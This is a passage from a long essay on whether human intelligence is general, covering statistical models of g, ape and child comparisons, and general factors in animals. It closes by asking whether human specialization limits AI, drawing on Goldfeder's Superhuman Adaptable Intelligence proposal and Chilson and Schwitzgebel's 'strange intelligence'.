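Psychologists who believe in theoretical *g* have disagreed about what it is. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and others later proposed mental speed, as *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* recounts. McGrew, who worked with Carroll, notes that even Carroll had doubts. Carroll thought *g* might reflect something in the brain that makes processing faster and more efficient, but he also wrote that it might be "merely a mathematical artifact". John Horn, whose work psychologists often combine with Carroll's into one theory, rejected *g* as a real ability.

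### Thomson's sampling model

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the positive manifold could arise without any general ability. His model has four steps:

1. The mind has a large number of small, independent elements. Being good at one says nothing about being good at another.
2. Each test draws on many of these elements, and a person's score is the total of how good they are at each one.
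3. Two tests that each draw on many elements will share some of them by chance.
4. The shared elements make the two scores correlate.

Suppose a mind has 100 elements and each test draws on 60 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 36 elements, because the second will include about 60% of the first test's 60. Their correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the number in each test, which is about 36 / 60 = 0.6. If every pair of tests correlates at about 0.6, a factor analysis will find one general factor that accounts for 60% of the variance, even though nothing in the mind corresponds to that factor.

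The model can also produce Spearman's hierarchy. Suppose test A draws on 81 of the 100 elements, test B on 64 and test C on 36. When two tests differ in size, their correlation is the number of elements they share divided by the square root of the product of their sizes.

| Tests | Shared elements, on average | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 51.84 | 51.84 / √(81 × 64) = 0.72 |
| A and C | 29.16 | 29.16 / √(81 × 36) = 0.54 |
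| B and C | 23.04 | 23.04 / √(64 × 36) = 0.48 |

These are the same three correlations that gave loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in the earlier example. A researcher with only the scores could not tell whether the tests drew on one general ability to different degrees or on different numbers of independent elements.

The finding that different sets of tests give nearly the same *g* doesn't settle the matter either, because any large set of tests will draw on nearly all the elements. If two sets each contained ten tests, and all twenty tests correlated with one another at 0.6, total scores on the two sets would correlate at about 0.94. Thomson's model therefore predicts the results from the Dutch seamen about as well as a general ability does.

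*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the sampling model as largely ignored but hard to dismiss, because it seems impossible to design a test that measures only one thing. A vocabulary test, for instance, also requires people to read, pay attention and remember the question. The model implies that the correlations between tests would disappear if psychologists could design pure ones.

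Spearman's pitch test is a problem for the model. He called it "a single monotonous act", so it should draw on few elements, but it correlated with classics at 0.66, almost as strongly as mathematics did. Nobody has a list of the elements, so a defender of the model can easily explain almost any correlation after the fact by saying that the two tests must share many of them. Here, the defender could say that staying alert through a boring test takes more elements than it seems to.

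The effects of brain damage are harder for Thomson's model to explain. In Woolgar and colleagues' patients, the loss of reasoning ability depended on damage to the multiple-demand network and not to the language network. If the elements were spread evenly through the brain and every test sampled them at random, the loss would depend on the extent of the damage and hardly at all on its location. The model could account for the finding only if some elements were more important for reasoning than others, as they are in a more recent version of the theory.

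### Process overlap theory

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published that version, process overlap theory, in 2016. In their theory, executive processes, such as controlling attention and keeping a goal in mind, are domain-general. Other processes are domain-specific and deal with only one kind of material, such as words or shapes. As *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains, tests draw on the executive processes more often than on the specific ones, instead of sampling all processes equally, as Thomson assumed.

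As a simplified example, suppose every test draws on 10 processes. Six come from a pool of 10 executive processes, and the other four come from a pool of eight that are specific to the test's subject. Any two tests share an average of 3.6 executive processes. A verbal test and a spatial test share nothing else, so they correlate at 0.36. Two verbal tests also share an average of two verbal processes, so they correlate at 0.56.

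All the correlations are still positive, but verbal tests now form one group and spatial tests another. Real scores have the same pattern, whereas random sampling from a single pool doesn't create such groups. In Kovacs and Conway's full theory, a weak executive process can act as a bottleneck, so that a person fails a problem even if their specific skills are good enough to solve it.

*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes a 2023 experiment that fits the theory. People worked on difficult pattern puzzles while a second task occupied part of their working memory. They solved fewer puzzles when the second task occupied the system that controls attention, but not when it occupied only short-term storage for sounds or images. This supports the idea that such puzzles depend heavily on executive control, and an experiment is better evidence about causes than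 a correlation. But the experiment tested only one kind of puzzle, and its result is also compatible with a single general ability.

*The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed*, a 2024 study, is less favorable to Kovacs and Conway's account. Participants did several tasks that psychologists use to measure different executive functions, and the researchers used a mathematical model of decisions to estimate how quickly each person took in the relevant information. One common factor explained the results for all these functions, and it reflected general speed of taking in information rather than anything specific to executive control. If this is right, Kovacs and Conway's separate executive processes may have something simpler behind them, closer to the single property that Spearman had in mind.

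### Mutualism

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities are independent in early childhood and become correlated because each helps the others grow. A larger vocabulary helps a child understand more explanations and so learn to reason better, and better reasoning helps the child work out the meanings of more new words.

A simple version of the theory has only two abilities. Each child has a natural limit for each ability, which depends on genes and surroundings, and the two limits are independent. The level a child eventually reaches in one ability is the child's limit for that ability plus a fraction, say one quarter, of the level reached in the other.

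| | Limit for vocabulary | Limit for reasoning | Final vocabulary | Final reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First child | 12 | 8 | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| Second child | 8 | 8 | 10.7 | 10.7 |

The first child starts with an advantage only in vocabulary but ends up ahead in both abilities. In a large group of children, the two abilities would correlate at about 0.47, although the limits don't correlate at all. With more abilities, much weaker influences can produce a similar correlation. If there are ten abilities and each adds only 7.5% of its level to each of the others, every pair will correlate at about 0.5.

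Unlike Thomson's model, the theory predicts that improvement in one ability leads to later improvement in another. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* cites studies that found that growth in one mathematical skill improved another, and that vocabulary and skill at pattern puzzles improved each other. The influences don't have to be strong or equal in both directions, and some pairs of abilities may affect each other only through a third.

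A recent study shows how hard these influences are to detect. Ren and colleagues measured fluid intelligence and associative learning (the ability to connect pieces of information) in 160 schoolchildren in China on three occasions. They looked at whether children who were above their own usual level in one ability did better than usual in the other at the next test, and concluded that the two abilities reinforce each other. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, a 2026 comment on the study, disputes that conclusion after reexamining the result with simulated data. Small samples are a common problem in this research, and many studies have tested children only twice, according to *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement*.

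The training experiments also count against strong mutualism, since practice at memory tasks barely improved reasoning. A supporter of mutualism could reply that a few weeks of training in adults can't reproduce years of childhood development. The broader gains from schooling fit mutualism better, although they could have other explanations.

Researchers have not settled on any of these explanations. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a 2021 review, describes *g* as a universal finding in sets of cognitive tests but says its cause is still a mystery. All of the explanations could be partly right, since abilities that share some processes might also strengthen each other as they develop.

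### Differences between people and the design of one mind

Whatever causes it, *g* describes differences between people, but the question of whether human intelligence is specialized is about the abilities a typical person has. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* makes this point about the usual theory of *g*, which interprets a group statistic as something inside each person.

If everyone had exactly the same powerful, all-purpose ability to reason, test scores would differ only because of specific skills and luck. The tests might then not correlate at all, and *g* would disappear, even though everybody would have general intelligence.

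Conversely, differences in brain size or health could produce *g* even if every mind consisted entirely of special-purpose modules. In the same way, a richer city may have better buses, hospitals and schools than a poorer one, even though these are separate services. The study in Ecuador presents the positive manifold as a challenge to the idea that the mind is made of independent modules. It does challenge that idea if "independent" means that the quality of each module varies independently from person to person, but not if it means only that the modules do separate jobs.

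### Chollet's physical fitness factor

In his 2019 paper, Chollet accepts that *g* is at the top of the hierarchy of human abilities, but questions whether that makes it general in any absolute sense. Intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can understand and do, since a test on which everyone scored zero would be pointless. Psychologists also judge a test by how well it predicts things people value, such as success at school. Because they choose tasks from within the human range, the results can't show how wide that range is.

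Chollet illustrates this with his comparison between the mind and the body. Suppose researchers gave many people athletic tests, such as a 100-meter run, a marathon, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws. Some of the results would form groups because, for instance, good lungs help with both the marathon and swimming. Chollet expects all the results to correlate positively, so the researchers could calculate a general factor of fitness just as psychologists calculate *g*.

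This factor would be real, and a coach could use it to predict who would do well at a new sport. But it would not mean that a very fit person could handle any physical task. The tests would not show how badly people do in space or on Venus, because they would all take place on Earth.

The analogy is a strong argument against using *g* to show that human intelligence is universal, but it gives less support to the view that human intelligence is narrow. If athletic tests can't show how many environments a body is unfit for, intelligence tests can't show how many problems a mind is unfit for. Chollet therefore has to rely on other evidence, such as people's difficulty finding the longest routes.

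The analogy also has a limit. A person can't grow gills, but can learn mathematics that describes a four-dimensional space or the inside of a star. Tools extend the body too, and have taken people to the deep sea and the Moon, but designing a submarine is mainly an intellectual achievement.

Chollet's point about the choice of tasks is more serious for machines. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* notes that language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. This doesn't show that they have an equally broad range of other abilities. A high score, like skill at chess, reveals less about a program than about a person, because the correlations between abilities found among people may not hold for a system that learned differently.

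### What g still rules out

The positive manifold is incompatible with a mind whose abilities share no processes, don't help each other grow, and don't depend on the same brain health. Thorndike and Woodworth believed in roughly this kind of mind.

The rival explanations also support the specialization claim less than they seem to. In Thomson's model, the same elements serve Latin, mathematics and music, so they can't be modules that each handle one kind of problem. Process overlap theory replaces one general ability with several domain-general processes. A critic who uses either theory against *g* therefore accepts that much of the mind works on many kinds of problem. Mutualism can begin with separate abilities, but they have to support each other across subjects. Only the explanation from shared health or brain size is compatible with a strictly modular mind, and it would have to account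 for the special role of the multiple-demand network in reasoning.

Test scores also bear on Kelly's claim that intelligence has no single scale, because *g* provides a rough one among people. "Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence" argues that any overall score is arbitrary, because equally reasonable ways of weighting the abilities would give different results. For human test scores, however, the weights make little difference, since people who do well on one large set of tests nearly always do well on another.

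But the scale is only a rough guide to any particular ability. Suppose one person is a standard deviation ahead of another on *g*, and each test has a loading of 0.71. The person with the higher *g* would still get the lower score on about one test in four, and would score higher on all of four tests only about a third of the time. Two people can often be compared on the whole even when neither is better at everything, as with Felten's baseball players.

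## Comparisons with other species and the role of culture

Comparisons with other animals can show what people have in common with one another, whereas test scores show how they differ. These comparisons also raise the best-known argument that human intelligence is general, that people do many things they did not evolve to do.

### Achievements that evolution did not select for

People learned to prove theorems, fly aircraft and work in spacesuits within the last few thousand years, which is too little time for evolution to have built a new ability for each. They must have used abilities that already existed for other reasons.

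Yudkowsky thinks humans solve a broader problem than octopuses do. In his reply for MIRI, he also writes that the human brain works better than other primate brains in a very wide range of environments, including many that natural selection did not optimize it for. To illustrate a large gap in ability, he imagines giving someone from 1517 the design for an air conditioner. They could not tell that it would cool a house, because they would not know how temperature depends on pressure. He thinks the gap between a human and a chimpanzee is similar but much larger.

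But the air conditioner example also supports the opposing view. People in 1517 had the same kind of brain as people today, so knowledge alone explains the gap between them.

Chollet also accepts that human abilities reach far beyond the conditions that shaped them, which he explains by arguing that evolution necessarily favors adaptability. He still calls people highly specialized because he compares their abilities with all conceivable tasks. Yudkowsky compares human abilities with those of other animals, so both descriptions can be correct.

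Achievements such as the Moon landings are strong evidence that human abilities extend beyond the tasks our ancestors faced. But this evidence includes only successes, and we can't count the problems people have never thought of trying. The landings also took the work of about 400,000 people and several centuries of physics, so they show what people can do together without showing how much of that ability was in each person's brain.

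### A test for children, chimpanzees and orangutans

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested two explanations of what makes humans different from other apes. One is that our brains, which are about three times the size of a great ape's, make us better at everything from memory to planning. If so, young children should outperform apes on all kinds of tasks. The other, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that humans evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with other people. Children would then outperform apes mainly on social tasks until they had absorbed more of their culture.

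The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, choosing the larger of two quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

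| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding goals and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but children did about twice as well on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the human advantage at this age is in social skills, and that their results do not support the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence.

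The averages depend heavily on a few trials. The test of learning by watching had only three trials but accounts for about two thirds of the children's lead over chimpanzees on the social tasks. The tie on tasks about causes and tools depends on a single trial with a stick, which 74% of chimpanzees and 23% of children passed. On the other three tasks in that group, such as using a noise to locate a reward, children averaged 80% and chimpanzees 63%.

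Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge another interpretation, that humans may be especially good at understanding hidden causes of all kinds, including other people's thoughts. That would be a much more general ability than a set of social skills. They suspect that it evolved for understanding people and only later extended to objects.

### Criticism and later studies

The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the study compared toddlers with adult or nearly adult animals. Human adults would do far better than chimpanzees on physical tasks too. The cultural intelligence hypothesis attributes this improvement after early childhood to what children learn from others, but their brains are also still developing, and testing children at one age can't separate the effects of learning from those of brain development.

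The apes may also have been at a disadvantage because humans designed and ran the tests. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no significant difference whether the partner was a human or a member of the animal's own species. The children were also shyer than the apes in a separate test of how they reacted to new people and objects.

Other researchers have since given the tasks to more species. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Macaques and ravens have far smaller brains than chimpanzees, so either brain size matters less than people assume or the tasks are too simple to reveal large differences.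 If the tasks are too simple, the tie between children and chimpanzees is weak evidence that the two have similar physical understanding.

*A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* cites other comparisons in which children did as well as or better than chimpanzees on physical tasks. Children were also more willing to switch from a solution they had learned to a more efficient one, which may indicate more flexible problem-solving in general. But most studies of this kind have tested children from Western, industrialized societies.

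The evidence for a human advantage in learning from others is therefore much stronger than the evidence that young children have no other advantage.

### Chollet's argument from culture

In a 2017 essay that Yudkowsky quotes at length, Chollet goes further than Herrmann and colleagues and argues that human intelligence is mostly outside the brain, in language, books, mathematics, tools and institutions. He writes that a smart human who grew up in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". A gifted person born 10,000 years ago, in his example, would probably have known one language with fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read.

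His main evidence is children who grew up without normal human contact. He says they do not develop human intelligence and can no longer acquire language or human behavior when they return to society.

He admits that evidence of this kind is scarce and hard to interpret. A boy known as Victor came out of the woods in southern France around 1800, and a doctor spent years teaching him, but he never learned to speak properly. Genie, a girl in California whose father had isolated her until she was 13, learned many words after her rescue in 1970 but never mastered grammar. Severe neglect can harm a child in many ways besides depriving them of culture, and some of these children may have had disabilities from birth. The cases make it likely that children need human company to develop normally, but they can't show how much of an adult's intelligence comes from culture.

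Yudkowsky replies that needing a normal childhood does not show where the ability resides. The visual cortex develops poorly without light, but that doesn't mean the instructions for seeing are in the light. As with the octopus's body, he argues that evolution had no reason to prepare people for conditions they never met. He thinks that if one child in ten had grown up in total darkness, the eye might have evolved to send the brain artificial shapes to practise on. Human brains could rely on other people's company in the same way they rely on light.

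Yudkowsky answers the argument from isolated children well, but he shows only that these cases can't measure culture's contribution, not that the contribution is small. Children need other people partly to trigger their development and partly to give them information. Nobody could work out calculus, medicine and metallurgy alone in one lifetime.

Raising another species among people tests more directly how much depends on the brain. In the early 1930s, two American psychologists raised a young chimpanzee called Gua with their baby son for nine months. She learned to use a cup and spoon but not to talk. Speech was an unfair test because chimpanzees have little control over their voices. But the apes in Herrmann and colleagues' study had also grown up in close contact with humans, and they still rarely learned from a demonstration. Human culture can make a brain much more capable only if the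 brain can learn from it.

### Whether culture explains human breadth or depends on it

Culture is cumulative when each generation learns what earlier ones discovered and adds to it. This explains how an ordinary student can solve equations that no one could solve a thousand years ago. But cumulative culture only works if people can already learn and invent a wide range of things.

Learning from others is specialized in that the information has to come from people, but it can be about any subject. A child can learn knots, songs and fractions by watching and listening, and then has to practise each one alone. If humans evolved a special talent for social learning, as Herrmann and colleagues believe, that talent would be a specialized route to general ability, and would not imply that people can learn only what their ancestors knew.

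Somebody also had to make each discovery for the first time. Yudkowsky observes that human civilization taught itself and "didn't learn from aliens". For example, when new schools in Nicaragua brought many deaf children together from the late 1970s, the children developed their own sign language, with a grammar that no adult had taught them. Since all human societies have language, this may show a specialized talent rather than a general one, but it shows that children can create culture as well as absorb it.

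A defender of Chollet could answer that invention requires less intelligence than it seems to. Some peoples of the Amazon prepare bitter cassava root in a series of steps that removes cyanide. Families could have copied their healthier neighbors and kept small changes that helped, so that the method improved over generations without anyone understanding why it worked.

Generations of small changes to a method may account for many traditional skills, but they can't explain the Moon landings. Apollo 11 landed safely on the first attempt, so its engineers could not have relied on this process. They had to work out what would happen on the Moon from general laws. They learned those laws from their culture, but they still had to apply them to a new situation.

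Culture and individual intelligence may also have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with Bornean orangutans, which are more solitary. All the animals lived in similar surroundings in zoos, but the Sumatran orangutans were better at solving problems. The researchers suggest that when a species has more chances to learn from others, evolution favors better learning in general, including learning alone.

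*Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes a similar theory about humans, whose brains roughly tripled in size over the last few million years. On this theory, the more useful knowledge a group had, the more its members gained from larger brains, which in turn allowed the group to build up more knowledge. Culture would then help explain people's broad abilities and also depend on them. The orangutans fit the theory, but they are only two species and may differ for other reasons.

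### General factors in other animals

If general intelligence evolved gradually, other animals may have some too. Researchers have looked for it by giving many members of one species several tests and checking whether the same individuals do well on all of them, as psychologists do when they calculate *g* in people.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed studies of animal cognition and concluded that they are consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. In mice, a single factor typically accounts for 30% to 40% of the variance in test scores. Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, found a general factor in cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey. Researchers have since reported similar factors in dogs and pigeons.

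Studies conflict on whether chimpanzees have a general factor of intelligence. When Herrmann and others reanalyzed the scores from their 2007 study, one factor was not enough to explain the differences among chimpanzees or among children. Since *g* is very well established in people, the tasks may be poor at detecting it. Another team gave a modified version of the tasks to 99 chimpanzees in 2014 and found a general factor. They estimated that genes accounted for about half of the variation in it.

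Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of tests. The average was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they call "relatively weak support" for general intelligence in animals. By comparison, human tests typically correlate at about 0.4 if one general factor accounts for 40% of their variance.

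The higher figures from mice don't contradict this. Most of them come from the first principal component, which includes variance specific to each test. The usual set of tests for mice has five tasks. If every pair correlated at 0.185, the first component would account for

(1 + 4 × 0.185) / 5 = 35%

of the variance, which is in the middle of the range for mice. Even five completely unrelated tests would give 20%. A study of pheasants, *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits*, shows how misleading the percentage can be. The first component accounted for 35% of the variance in four traits, but the correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.24, and birds that scored high on this component tended to do worse at telling visual patterns apart.

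Poirier and colleagues' average may be too low, however, because tests of animals are unreliable. Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues (2018) found in *The repeatability of cognitive performance* that an animal's results are only weakly consistent when it is retested, with average repeatability between 0.15 and 0.28. If both tests had a repeatability of 0.28, Spearman's correction for measurement error would raise a correlation of 0.185 to 0.66. A repeatability of 0.15 would give an impossible figure above 1, so the calculation is too crude for an estimate, but it does show that weak correlations could hide a stronger connection.

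*General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, points out that a factor may also appear because several tests all measure the same simple process, such as learning to associate two things. Scott-Phillips and Barton object more broadly to Burkart and colleagues' approach. They argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, and that researchers can't infer from it how an animal's mind works or evolved. The same difficulty applies to *g* in people.

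Burkart and colleagues accept that researchers need to check whether these factors reflect general intelligence. They propose that both human and animal minds combine two kinds of specialized skill. Primary modules develop automatically with fixed content, such as a kitten's tendency to pounce on small moving things. Secondary modules are learned and become automatic with practice, as reading does in people. A general ability to learn could therefore give an adult many fast, specialized skills.

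Comparisons between species bear more directly on Kelly's claim that nobody can rank animals by intelligence. In 2006, Robert Deaner and two colleagues combined many studies of primates and found that some groups, especially the great apes, tended to do better across different kinds of task. This is evidence for a rough order among primates. But Herrmann and colleagues note that none of those tasks tested social skills. They also cite research in which dogs did worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones, which supports Kelly's claim.

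### General intelligence as an adaptation to novelty

Natural selection favors solutions to recurring problems. This makes general intelligence puzzling, since its main use is to solve new problems. Cosmides and Tooby suggest that it comes from many specialized mechanisms working together. Kanazawa, in *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2004), objects that they don't explain how the mechanisms would combine.

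Kanazawa proposes instead that general intelligence is itself a specialized mechanism for dealing with novel problems. He thinks life on the African savanna changed so little that our ancestors rarely had to reason. They could eat whatever tasted good, for example, because evolution had matched their tastes to nutritious food. But occasionally lightning set fire to the bushes near a camp, a drought destroyed the usual food, or a flood separated someone from their group. People who could reason their way out were more likely to survive. General intelligence became important in every part of life, he argues, only because nearly everything around us is now new in evolutionary terms.

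This mechanism does not seem specialized. Fires, droughts and floods have little in common except that they were unfamiliar, and general intelligence means the ability to handle many kinds of unfamiliar problems. By calling the mechanism specialized, Kanazawa places general intelligence within a modular theory of the mind but does not make it any narrower.

Kanazawa's theory predicts that people with high *g* should do better only on problems that are new in evolutionary terms, with no advantage in choosing a mate or noticing a cheater. Cosmides and Tooby's theory implies that they should do better on both kinds of problem. In Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman describes a study in which he and three colleagues found that general intelligence predicted success on Wason's card problems, even when the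 problems were about familiar matters such as social exchange. This counts against Kanazawa's theory, although the card problems may be a poor test of how people detect cheaters in real life.

Other critics say that Kanazawa confuses two meanings of general intelligence. An adaptation is usually a trait that nearly all members of a species share, whereas *g* describes how people differ. His picture of an unchanging past is also doubtful. The period he describes included the ice ages, and people had spread from Africa to Australia and the Arctic before it ended. New problems were probably much more common than he assumes, which would make it easier for evolution to favor an ability to solve them.

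The psychologists Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald also think general intelligence evolved to deal with novelty, but they describe it as domain-general. In their account, evolution gave people lasting goals, such as finding food and gaining status, and flexible ways to reach them. Working memory and reasoning by analogy let people combine information from specialized systems when no ready-made solution exists. The goals would provide the guidance that Cosmides thinks a general mind would lack.

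Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, argues that neither theory solves the original puzzle. A problem that happens only once can't shape a species over many generations. He suggests that evolution adapted general intelligence to abstract relations that are the same in old and new situations. For instance, every fire is different, but causes always come before effects, and similar things tend to behave similarly. A mind that evolved to use such regularities could learn about places its ancestors never saw.

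## Whether specialized human minds limit what AI can become

The argument against superintelligence is based on a fact about people, and its conclusion is a limit on machines. To see how much the fact supports that conclusion, we can assume each of the three claims about human intelligence is true and ask what it would mean for AI.

### Granting the three claims

Even if humans are not universal, their limits would apply to machines only if machines had the same weaknesses, and often they don't. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel note in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that people can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A cheap computer can do that in a fraction of a second. Machines could therefore have a wider range of abilities than people, as Chollet accepts.

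The claim that human intelligence is specialized slightly supports the possibility of superhuman machines. If evolution tuned people for a small range of tasks, they are probably far from the best possible at most others. Goldfeder and colleagues reason this way, and they expect AI to be especially valuable where human judgment is predictably poor, such as in statistics with many variables.

Suppose instead that the human mind is made of special-purpose parts. People have still built particle accelerators and written symphonies, so special-purpose parts must be enough for that. Engineers could give a machine better versions of the same parts, or add parts for problems no animal ever had to solve, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a data center can use millions of times as much power. But somebody has to build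 each part, which could make progress slow and expensive.

Finally, Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require a single scale of ability, because it compares a machine with people in each domain. A machine far ahead in virtually all of them would qualify, even if nobody could say how much more intelligent it was overall. In his reply to Kelly, Felten goes further and grants all five of Kelly's "heresies" for the sake of argument. He writes that superintelligence could still exist, because it only has to outperform us and doesn't have to resemble human intelligence or grow without limit.

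*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no equivalent of the degree Celsius, a unit that always stands for the same amount of difference. Without such a unit, it is unclear what it means to say that AI is improving exponentially or that a new model is a big leap. This is a good reason to distrust some graphs of AI progress. But people could still notice machines overtaking them at one task after another without a unit of intelligence.

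### Why finite resources favor specialists

None of the three claims by itself implies a limit on AI. Goldfeder and colleagues have a better argument, based on what any system, human or not, gives up to be general.

They argue first from biology that an organism able to live in many environments has traits suited to each but never the ideal combination for any one. It therefore tends to lose to specialists in each place. They see the same pressure in markets, where companies that fall below a certain standard disappear, and they expect customers to abandon AI systems that cost too much or make too many mistakes in the areas that matter to them. Humans are an awkward case for the biological argument, having spread to nearly every habitat on land and displaced many specialists.

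The argument from machine learning is stronger. Training one network on several tasks can cause "negative transfer", in which learning one task makes the network worse at another. This happens when the tasks compete for the same limited capacity or require opposite changes to the same connections. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some large models reduce the problem by sending each input to only a few specialized sub-networks. For example, a model might have 64 sub-networks but run only two at a time. They regard the use of this design as an admission that breadth comes from repeated specialization.

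Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shape of a protein. Its designers chose its structure and training for this one task, and it was far more accurate than earlier methods. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that had to fold both proteins and laundry could match a specialist at either. They accept that methods that make good use of more computing power usually beat those that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Engineers may therefore need to know less and less about proteins to build such a system, but Goldfeder and colleagues still expect it to benefit from concentrating on proteins.

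This is a reasonable case for building specialized machines, but it compares them with general ones, not with people. A general system could be worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein shapes and still be much better than any biologist. It could also run AlphaFold as a tool.

Goldfeder and colleagues write that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry could match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by routing the two tasks to different parts of itself. The networks that learned to recognize both faces and objects developed a similar separation without being designed to. With this exception, the argument is about how to organize a capable system rather than how capable one system can be.

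The paper by Goldfeder and colleagues has had few detailed replies. Machine Learning Times' *AGI Is Infeasible. Instead, Pursue Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* welcomes it as a much-needed change of direction for the industry. *Immediate Thoughts*, a March 2026 blog post, agrees that human intelligence is specialized but rejects the case for specialist AI. The blogger argues that an organism can't easily change its environment, whereas engineers can change an AI system's structure, cost and computing power. The blogger would rather see researchers reduce negative transfer than give up on general systems, and asks why one AI shouldn't fold both proteins and laundry if it is cheap and good at both.

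The blogger overstates the difference, since computing power costs money and AI systems have limits too. But those limits can change, and a trade-off that constrains an animal with a fixed brain may not constrain an AI system that can be twice as large next year. Finite resources are therefore a reason to expect generality to be expensive rather than impossible.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

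Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which is more ambitious than the word "specialization" suggests. SAI is AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills.

The table compares this goal with the two older ideas that the argument from human specialization is supposed to undermine.

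| Idea | Where it must exceed people | When |
|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | All intellectual activities | From the start |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Virtually all domains of interest | From the start |
| SAI | Any task humans can do, including physical ones | After time to adapt |

The main difference is in the last column. Goldfeder and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a system with finite resources to perform a vast range of tasks well, so they require only that it can learn each one, and they say explicitly that it does not have to master everything humans do as a whole. An SAI might therefore be excellent at law this month and at surgery the next, without ever being excellent at both at the same time.

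That restriction is real but weak for software. Anyone who can copy a program can train one copy in law and another in surgery, then let them work together. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves suggest combining specialists into larger systems. Humans also design AI, so a system that met Goldfeder and colleagues' definition could learn to design AI better than its own designers, which is the first step in Good's loop.

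The proposal also brings back a form of general intelligence. A collection of specialists can handle a new kind of problem only if one of them happens to suit it or if the system can produce a new specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure the second ability. They think it requires generic knowledge, which a system could acquire by finding patterns in unlabeled data, and a "world model" that lets it predict the results of its actions. A system that can use such knowledge to learn almost any useful task has general intelligence in the ordinary sense, even if its designers call it something else. Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is closest to Chollet's.

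### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel offer a different reason to doubt that AI will surpass people at everything. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals. In their view, general intelligence is real but has a huge number of dimensions.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence may be far better than people in some areas and far worse in others, and may follow a brilliant answer with a mistake that no person would make. For example, researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people notice nothing, yet an image classifier gives it a different label. Critics have taken such failures as proof that classifiers don't understand what they classify. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments which found that the programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people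 can't see. They compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

They conclude that one bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system has little general intelligence, and that a high IQ score doesn't show that it has much. Both conclusions seem right, though a pattern of mistakes across many tasks would be stronger evidence of limited general intelligence than a single mistake. Odd failures can also do great harm in jobs such as surgery, even if they reveal little about overall ability.

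Direct comparisons support the idea that people and AI models have different cognitive profiles. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapted a test in which the player searches for tokens hidden in boxes and should avoid boxes already ruled out. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 on average without a record of their moves and 0.98 with one, so memory was their main difficulty. The AI models always had the full record, but several still scored close to zero on the hard version when they saw the boxes only as a picture. Adding a description in words, which contained no new information, raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 0.63 to 0.99, so the models' difficulty was in using the picture reliably.

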